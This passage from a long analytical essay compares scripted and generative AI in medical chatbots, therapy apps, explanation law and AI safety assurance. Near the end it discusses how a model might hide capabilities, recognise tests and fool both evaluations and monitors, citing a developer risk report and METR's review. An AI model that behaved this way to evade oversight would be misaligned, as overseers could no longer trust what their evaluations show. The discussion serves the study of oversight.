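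None of these tests measures how many fixed rules companies run, so they can't show directly whether that number is falling. They do suggest that better models have replaced the rules that scripted conversations, and that the rules controlling money and identity are still worth having in late 2026.

Who writes the rules may change sooner. The effort of writing them was one of the pipeline's main weaknesses, and researchers now test whether AI can do that work. In *τ^τ-Bench* (September 2026), an AI agent has to build a customer service agent for a client, using the client's documents and answers to its questions. The 53 tasks are tidier than real projects, because every policy the agent needs is in a document or known to the client, and the documents agree with one another. Real companies leave some policies unwritten and contradict themselves in others, so someone still has to notice, for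 example, that an airline has two conflicting refund rules before either can be put into code.

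## Medical and therapy chatbots, rule-based and generative

A company can let a language model talk freely about refunds because code controls the money. Medical advice has no such safeguard, and a wrong sentence alone can keep someone who is having a heart attack at home. Several companies therefore built health chatbots from material that clinicians had written or checked, and cited this as a reason to trust them. Two of these chatbots have close generative counterparts: Babylon's symptom checker did much the same job as Google's AMIE, and the therapy app Woebot did much the same job as Dartmouth College's Therabot.

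### A diagnosis from three nodes

Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked about symptoms, listed possible causes and recommended one of six actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Babylon presented the chatbot's transparency as an advantage over machine learning. Its chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, said in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that staff could "look under the hood" and follow the system's reasoning.

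The system was a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, describe three layers: risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Health statistics supplied the frequency of each disease, and doctors estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. Deep learning helped interpret what patients typed and speed up the calculations, but people could read the medical knowledge itself.

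A network with one node in each layer shows how the diagnosis changes. The nodes are smoking, heart attack and chest pain, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose that 2% of the smokers who consult the chatbot are having a heart attack, and 1% of the non-smokers. Chest pain affects 80% of people having a heart attack and 10% of everyone else. When a smoker reports chest pain, the network applies Bayes' rule:

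P(heart attack) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 / 0.114 = 14%

The answer about chest pain has raised the probability from 2% to 14%. For a non-smoker, it would have risen from 1% to 7.5%.

The system then calculates the expected harm of each possible recommendation. If leaving a heart attack untreated counts as 100 points of harm, advising this smoker to stay at home has an expected harm of 14. If calling an ambulance always counts as 5 points, to discourage needless calls, the ambulance is the better choice. Someone who disagrees with the advice can identify which number they dispute.

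A symptom can have many causes, which would normally make the tables very large. If ten diseases can cause chest pain, a full table needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of diseases. Babylon assumed that each disease causes a symptom independently of the others, so it needed only ten numbers. If a heart attack causes pain 80% of the time and a panic attack 50% of the time, someone having both has a 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% chance of pain.

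### The 81% exam score

In June 2018 Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, announced at the Royal College of Physicians that the company's chatbot had scored 81% on a medical exam, against an average of 72% for human doctors. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the company's own paper from the same month, describes a much more modest test of 51 practice cases, covering only the diagnostic part of the exam for general practitioners. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the system's first three suggestions, which happened in 13 of 15 cases from one set and 27 of 36 from another. Averaging the two percentages gives 81%, while pooling the cases gives 78%. The 72% was the average pass mark for the whole exam, not the average doctor's score.

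The main experiment was better. Independent doctors wrote 100 cases, GPs acted them out as patients, and the chatbot and seven other GPs tried to diagnose them. Those seven GPs saw between 47 and 78 cases each.

| Measure | Babylon | Average of seven doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease was on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Share of listed diseases that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Advice was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum | 97.0% | 93.1% |
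| Advice was within the judge's acceptable range | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| List was acceptable to the outside judge | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| List was acceptable to Babylon's first GP | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| List was acceptable to Babylon's second GP | 53.0% | 71.1% |

The first four rows support the claim that the system was roughly comparable to doctors on these cases. However, one doctor found the disease only 64% of the time, and excluding that doctor raises the doctors' average to 87%. The last three rows are less favorable to the system. Ratings from Babylon's own GPs improved markedly when the team shortened the lists, so part of the difference may reflect a preference for shorter lists.

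Every case concerned a disease already in the network, which left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children. The "patients" were also doctors, who know which details matter and what to call them. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) raised this last problem in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to The Lancet. According to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018), they praised Babylon for describing its system in fair detail but found no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and thought it might do significantly worse. Johri replied that the study had never claimed superiority in natural settings and that the paper called for larger trials with real patients, which was accurate about the paper but a poor defence of the announcement.

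### Chest pain and the missed red flags

Babylon supplemented its probabilistic network with fixed rules for emergencies, which triggered a particular action whenever a patient reported certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms, whatever the network calculated. These rules should have been the safest part of the system, but the most damaging criticism concerned the cases they were meant to catch.

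David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the National Health Service (NHS), posted dozens of screen recordings of the chatbot between 2017 and 2020. MedCity News' *Babylon Health's CEO 'Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes'* recounts several in which it responded to symptoms of a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs by suggesting care at home. For another of Watkins's invented patients, a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, it gave gastritis or a sickle cell crisis as the likely diagnosis. Undark describes two tests with a 59-year-old smoker who had sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot raised the possibility of serious heart problems and recommended emergency care when the patient was a man, but suggested only depression or a panic attack for a woman with the same details.

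The three-node network shows one way this could happen. If someone enters 0.2% instead of 2% as the rate of heart attacks among women who smoke, chest pain raises the probability only to 1.6%. The expected harm of staying at home then falls to 1.6 points, and the system no longer recommends an ambulance, which is scored at 5 points. Every step is readable and the arithmetic is correct. The 0.2% could also come from real statistics, in which case the fault would be in the weight the designers gave to a missed heart attack.

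Babylon called Watkins a troll and said that only 20 of his 2,400 tests had revealed "genuine errors", a figure repeated in Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*. That is 0.8%, but the rate is a poor measure of the danger to patients, because Watkins was looking for faults and Babylon decided which ones counted. The UK's medical devices regulator wrote to Watkins in December 2020 that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share", as Lintern (2021) reported in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*. Babylon answered that the regulator had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalty.

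Watkins found these errors by typing in symptoms and filming the replies, without inspecting the network. Anyone could test a black box the same way. The readable network should have made each error easier to trace and repair, yet Watkins said in 2020 that some basic faults from 2017 were still there.

### Why Babylon collapsed

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021, valued at $4.2 billion. In August 2023 its US business entered liquidation and its UK subsidiary went into administration. The American company eMed bought most of what was left, paying £500,000 for the UK telemedicine service, according to HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023).

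This is weak evidence about hand-built AI, because software was a tiny part of the business by then. The company's annual report, reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *BABYLON HOLDINGS LTD* (2023), shows that licensing software brought in 2.6% of revenue in 2022. Another 92.5% came from US contracts under which Babylon received a fixed sum for each member and paid that member's medical bills. These contracts brought in $1,026 million, and the bills came to $1,017 million. That left $9 million toward all other costs, and research and development alone cost $79 million.

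Former senior employees gave further business reasons in Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023). The company took on too many products and countries, lost money on its NHS patients, and went public through a merger with a shell company whose investors withdrew at the last moment, leaving Babylon $300 million short. In Missouri, many of its new members had no smartphone that could run the app.

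Babylon also had technical failures. Hugh Harvey, who worked there in 2016 and 2017, told Sifted that the chatbot he found when he arrived ran on a spreadsheet of pathways written by junior doctors. The Bayesian network that followed still depended on probabilities that doctors typed in. Baker and colleagues had described adapting the network to a new region as relatively straightforward, because only the numbers needed to change. But in South-East Asia, where a headache and fever may mean dengue instead of a cold, Babylon employed scores of local doctors to enter those numbers. DARPA had complained of the same expense in early symbolic systems.

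The two kinds of failure are connected in the American contracts, which could be profitable only if the technology kept members out of hospital. INFORMS (2023), the professional society for operations research, argues that it did not do so for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. But even a perfectly accurate symptom checker might not have lowered their hospital bills, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence about the network's accuracy.

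### AMIE and 98 clinic patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a general language model, Gemini 2.5, that Google gave instructions for each phase of a medical interview but did not retrain on medical data. It has no diagram of diseases for a doctor to correct. During a conversation it keeps written notes on the patient, the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. People can read these notes, but they may be as incomplete as any chain of thought.

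Unlike Babylon's 2018 study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested its chatbot, AMIE, on real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 adults with an urgent but non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before a doctor's appointment, which 98 of them kept. A physician watched every chat live by video, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, became distressed because of the AI or asked to end the session.

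No physician had to stop a chat, but supervisors stepped in with a remark three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. The study later appeared in The Lancet, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. Zero stops in 100 chats is reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or 30,000 per million chats. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer and English as their main language.

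Eight weeks later, a panel established each patient's final diagnosis from their records. AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was in the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. According to Olsen, in *Study: Symptom checkers' diagnostic, triage accuracy is low*, a review of 48 older symptom checkers found that they ranked the right diagnosis first only 19% to 38% of the time. Those checkers were tested on different cases.

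The 90% is probably somewhat too high. In 52 of the cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel had to rely on the judgement of a doctor who had received AMIE's list before the appointment. A doctor who read "sinusitis" on the list may have been more inclined to diagnose it. Accuracy was still high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, which suggests this effect doesn't explain most of the result.

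Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, point out that AMIE could not examine the patient or see the medical record. That is a reasonable explanation, but a chatbot used without a doctor would usually have the same limitations.

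The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE's help, so it cannot show whether the chats improved care. A larger trial is meant to fill this gap. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced in February that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would compare the AI with standard practice across the United States, once an ethics board had approved the plan.

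### When nobody is supervising

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so without a doctor's supervision. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

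When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often left important details out of their first message, and when a model did mention a relevant condition, they frequently failed to include it in their answer. A chatbot that performs well when a doctor describes the symptoms may do much worse with a frightened person who doesn't know to mention pain spreading to the jaw. Fraser and colleagues had raised this objection to Babylon's study seven years earlier.

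Bean's participants used models from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. AMIE's instructions make it lead the interview, whereas a general chatbot tends to answer whatever the user asks. Babylon's chatbot also asked follow-up questions, choosing those most useful for confirming or ruling out a disease. So the problem lies partly in interview design, and neither a readable network nor a larger model automatically fixes it.

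### Woebot's written replies

In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so its wording matters more. Woebot, launched in 2017 by the psychologist Alison Darcy, offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Writers working with clinicians wrote all its replies in advance. Machine learning helped classify what the user typed, and a branching script then selected the reply. A clinician could therefore read everything Woebot might say to a patient, which is a stronger assurance than anyone can give about a language model.

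In an early trial, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Molly Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either Woebot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression symptoms had fallen significantly more in the Woebot group, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. The trial was small and short, and two of its authors had ties to the company, but it tested the product on the kind of people who would use it.

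Clinicians had approved each reply, but they could not check it against every message a user might send. In December 2018 the BBC sent Woebot a message in which a child reported being sexually abused. Woebot expressed sympathy and then praised the user for caring about connection, a line that was harmless in the script but appalling as a response to that message. Misread messages had caused the same problem in the old customer service pipelines.

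### Therabot's six hours of conversation

Therabot generates its replies. Its developers at Dartmouth first trained a model on conversations from internet support forums, then on transcripts of therapy sessions. They disliked both results, so they wrote their own example dialogues, based on established treatments, and trained the model on those. Experts wrote much of the material behind Therabot, as they had for Woebot, but it served as training examples instead of a script.

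In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The 3.5-point difference is about 0.6 standard deviations by simple division, or about 0.85 by the trial's statistical model. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot.

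Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

Part of the benefit may have come from receiving any attention, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. Woebot's script could not have produced unapproved medical advice, but staff would still have had to step in to help a suicidal user if its classifier had missed the message.

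### Pooling the trials

The results for Woebot and Therabot are not directly comparable because their trials differed in participants, length of treatment and control groups. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials, can even out some of these differences. The usual measure of effect is Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

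Du and colleagues (2025) pooled results for rule-based and language-model chatbots separately. Rule-based chatbots had a small, statistically significant effect on depression (g = 0.27). On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the Therabot trial, that is about 1.6 points more improvement than in the control group. The result for language-model chatbots was inconclusive.

These results don't show that generative bots are ineffective, or that they work less well than scripted ones. An inconclusive result is compatible with no effect, but it may be equally compatible with an effect larger than 0.27. Testing each group against zero also doesn't show whether the two groups differ. Trials of generative bots were still few in 2025 and varied a great deal, so any average of them is uncertain.

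Earlier reviews illustrate how much the answer depends on which trials go in:

- Han Li and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect on depression, g = 0.64, but with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.12. The few generative systems in their review appeared to do better than those that selected written replies.
- Wenjun Zhong and colleagues (2024) combined 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants and found g = 0.26 for depression, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.34. Three months later the benefit was no longer detectable.

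The small effect of rule-based bots is therefore better established than that of generative bots, but it may not last. A direct comparison would be more informative than any of these averages. The company behind Woebot ran one. Timothy Campellone and colleagues (2025) assigned 160 adults to either a scripted or a generative version of its app for two weeks. People used the two versions about equally often and were about equally satisfied, and neither version caused a serious adverse event. The trial was too short and too small to show which version works better as a treatment or to detect rare harms.

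### What the written rules secured

The best evidence that vetted wording has value comes from Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered on its website. Tessa began as a scripted programme for preventing eating disorders, and the company that ran it later added a generative feature. In May 2023, users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and regular weighing, which could be dangerous for the people it served, and the association took it offline. The original script could not have given that advice, because the researchers who designed the script had not included it.

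That guarantee covers only what the chatbot may say. It did not help Woebot recognise a report of abuse, give Babylon's doctors the right numbers, or keep people talking. The six hours that participants spent with Therabot suggest that patients may not hold back from a system whose replies nobody has approved, although these participants had volunteered for a trial and knew that researchers were involved.

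Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025 despite its vetted content, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing approval. The company's leaders had also come to believe that language models would make a better chatbot than their scripted one, but the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate them.

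## Whether users, regulators and safety reviewers refused opaque systems

Woebot used a vetted script but still faced the cost of US approval, although forecasters had expected users, regulators and safety reviewers to be hardest on opaque systems. DARPA thought people would use such systems less, Rudin wanted policymakers to restrict them, and a group of safety researchers argued that nobody should trust advanced AI without a mathematical guarantee.

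### Heavy use and low trust

The U.S. Department of Defense, summarising DARPA's forecast, wrote that autonomous systems' "inability to explain their decisions and actions to human users will limit their effectiveness", and called explainable AI "essential" if soldiers were to understand, trust and manage such systems.

Many people used opaque AI systems even though they did not trust them. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, about a tenth of the world's population. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release,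 trust had fallen as use grew. Among developers surveyed by Stack Overflow, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%.

It can make sense to use a tool you distrust. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a function by hand. An AI tool drafts it in one minute and the programmer spends six minutes testing the draft, but 30% of drafts are useless, and the programmer then has to write the function by hand. The average time is 1 + 6 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes. The programmer saves nearly half the time, and could still truthfully say in a survey that the tool isn't accurate. The saving would disappear only if testing took 20 minutes.

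In the Melbourne survey, 66% of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes at work. Some people use AI because their employer expects them to. Someone asked about "AI" in general may think of faked videos or lost jobs but still use a chatbot to find recipes.

DARPA's reasoning is stronger for decisions that nobody can check in time. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Companies have also limited what language models may decide, for example by leaving refunds to ordinary code. But the Salesforce executives who wanted more fixed rules complained that models were inconsistent, not that they were opaque, and an explanation would not have fixed that. The prediction that people would refuse opaque systems has failed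 for everyday use, and where people do hold back, unreliability explains their reluctance at least as well as opacity does.

### The disputed right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding.

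Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. On their reading, an applicant could learn in general how a bank's system worked, but not why it had refused their application. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision, so the regulation's binding articles did amount to a right to explanation.

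In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

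The court was concerned with whether the applicant could understand the explanation, whatever kind of model made the decision. The bank could meet that standard for any black box by telling the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. Publishing the network's weights would be exact but would not meet the standard, because the applicant could not understand them. The court also answered Rudin's complaint that nobody knew whether the European right required an explanation to be accurate. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of a different procedure is not enough.

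Having a human sign off on a decision does not always exempt it from the law either. In December 2023 the same court had ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The GDPR may still change, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), proposed amendments still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026, after disagreement among governments delayed a vote.

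### Article 86 and its timetable

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people a plainer right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision seriously affects the person and the system is used for a purpose listed as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out that the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system, which in a credit decision would be the bank, and that it applies even when a human took part in the decision.

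The applicant may not be able to use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended timetable, *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system and those that require developers to supply the instructions a bank would need to write an explanation. If an applicant made a request in December 2026, the bank could reply that its network is not yet legally high-risk, and it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

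The European Union said it delayed its rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late, national authorities were slow to prepare, and these delays raised costs, not because opaque systems had proved impossible to explain. It also confirmed that high-risk systems put on the market before the requirements apply need not meet them unless their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces an opaque system early enough could therefore avoid many of the rules for years.

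Even when they apply in full, the rules will not forbid black boxes. A high-risk system has to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, which the bank might achieve with documentation and post-hoc explanations. The Act's outright bans concern what a system does, whether or not people can understand how it works. For example, since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

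### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

One accepted way to find the reasons, under the official commentary on Regulation B, is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. In the additive model described earlier, the applicant scored +0.3 for the job, +0.2 for the debts and −1.1 for the missed payments. Suppose the averages are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.2. The applicant is above average on the job, 0.1 below on debts and 0.9 below on missed payments, so the letter lists missed payments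 first.

A neural network has no separate score for each factor. The lender can estimate these scores with SHAP, which also compares the applicant with an average, but other explanation methods may rank the factors differently. The commentary requires the lender to describe accurately the factors it actually considered, but not to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lawful letter can therefore leave the applicant guessing what to change, so the requirement is weaker than the one the European court suggested.

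In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for their decisions, so they could not use a model whose reasons they could not identify. The bureau also warned, as Rudin had, that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and said that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation. This guidance came close to refusing some opaque systems outright, but it still allowed a black box with a validated explanation.

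The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, after a change of government. But guidance only interprets the duty to give reasons, which comes from an act of Congress and was still law in 2026.

### Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of the proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem.

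EU law and the US credit rules contain neither requirement, and no other jurisdiction appears to have adopted either. The stronger rule would also be hard to enforce, because someone has to find the interpretable model to show that it exists, and the organisation that wants the black box has little reason to look.

The rule's effect would depend on what counts as the same performance. On the typical dataset, an additive model has an AUC of 0.900, boosted trees 0.902 and the best pretrained network 0.917. If any measurable advantage justified a black box, the bank could choose either of the more accurate models. If regulators ignored differences below 0.005, they would rule out the boosted trees but not the pretrained network. Rudin made the proposal when boosted trees were among the strongest rivals to interpretable models on tabular data, so it would have restricted lenders far more then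 than now.

The milder rule has held up better. A bank can fit an additive model in seconds, and comparing it with the opaque model would show how much accuracy the bank gains from the opaque one. Most arguments about whether a black box was necessary lack this evidence.

### What medical regulators asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed many opaque systems. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images, where neural networks do best. But in November 2025 the law firm Orrick reported in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* that the agency had not yet cleared any mental health tool that used generative AI.

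Opacity was not the main obstacle when the FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. They wanted clinical trials using established measures of depression, counts of the warning signs the chatbot missed, and a gradual move from use under a clinician's supervision to more independent use. They also wanted a plan for handing patients to a person, and continued monitoring after release because a model's behaviour can change over time. The law firm Orrick mentions explainability once, in a longer list of likely safeguards. A developer could meet most of the advisers' requests without anyone understanding the model, and a fully scripted chatbot would also have to be shown to work.

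In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, though licensed professionals may still use it for tasks such as paperwork. The law depends on who is treating the patient, so it would also bar an interpretable model from providing therapy.

### Proof before release

Researchers can run a trial to measure how often a chatbot misses a warning sign, but they cannot keep a trial going until a catastrophe happens, so some safety researchers concluded that advanced AI would need a different kind of evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof was the only way to guarantee control, because even an AI far more intelligent than people cannot prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check its proofs.

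They set out a three-step path:

1. An AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. An AI rewrites these as ordinary code, along with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people.
3. Computer chips refuse to run any code that lacks such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the powerful systems people deployed in this way "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of networks looked too messy to verify. Networks would instead help write the code and find the proofs. This is a strong form of the prediction that trustworthy AI would need symbolic architectures.

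*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a broader family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

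An automatic insulin pump, with invented figures, shows how a world model, a specification and a proof fit together. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points. The specification is that no dose may lower blood sugar below 4. A neural network suggests doses, and a short program limits each one to (g − 4) / 3 units, where g is the current reading, and gives nothing if g is 4 or less. The largest fall a dose can cause is therefore 3 × (g − 4) / 3 = g − 4, which leaves the patient at 4 or above. This proof covers every dose the network could suggest, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

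Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. They accept that testing can support a limited claim, such as that a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles if it covers that distance without the test driver intervening. Even that evidence is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing this test. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles, and the result applies only if the roads and other drivers stay the same.

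### A model of the whole world

The insulin proof is valid only for a patient whose blood sugar falls by at most 3 points per unit. If exercise makes the patient more sensitive, one unit might lower it by 4. The 2 units that the program allows at a reading of 10 would then bring the patient's blood sugar down to 2, which is dangerously low.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. His main objection was that even after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA should require proof that a design is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material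 in the human body does. A language model that writes emails, advises patients and runs software affects far more of the world than a DNA machine.

Hatfield-Dodds also thought that networks have far too many weights to verify directly, and that hand-verifiable software would lose to machine learning wherever learning works best. The second point is close to Sutton's bitter lesson, but does not apply to the insulin pump, where the proof covers the small program around the network and the network can be any size.

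Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that a guarantee can be useful even if the world model is incomplete, as in cryptography and aircraft control. The pump could also watch for readings that its model rules out, such as a fall of 4 points after one unit, and switch to a safe mode. That works if the warning comes early enough to act on. An equivalent warning is harder to identify for an AI that is persuading someone to do something harmful.

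Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon get much better at proving theorems, and results in research mathematics show that it has. Specifying what to prove has turned out to be harder. Nobody has written a specification of harm that covers everything a general assistant might do, and none of the leading language models has come with a proven guarantee against harm.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has since proposed a design that relies less on a hand-written model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would hold several theories and weight them by how well they fit the evidence. People could also use it as a guardrail to assess another AI's proposed actions. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious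 harm under a theory with a weight of 0.9, and a 20% chance under a rival theory with a weight of 0.1. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the risk under the favoured theory is below that limit.

This protects against overconfidence only if one of the theories includes the danger. Bengio founded LawZero with $40 million from donors in June 2025 to build the system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had a formal safety case for the design by July 2026. That is still some way from a working guardrail that can keep up with the strongest agents.

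### How developers justify release instead

Without a proof, developers argue from many pieces of imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from eight claims, none of which is that people can follow how the models work. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

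Several layers of protection can be much safer than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose tests miss a dangerous model one time in ten, and monitors miss its harmful actions one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 100. But a model that is good at appearing harmless might fool both, and the combined failure rate could then be close to one in ten. The claim about hidden capabilities is therefore especially important, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

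Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

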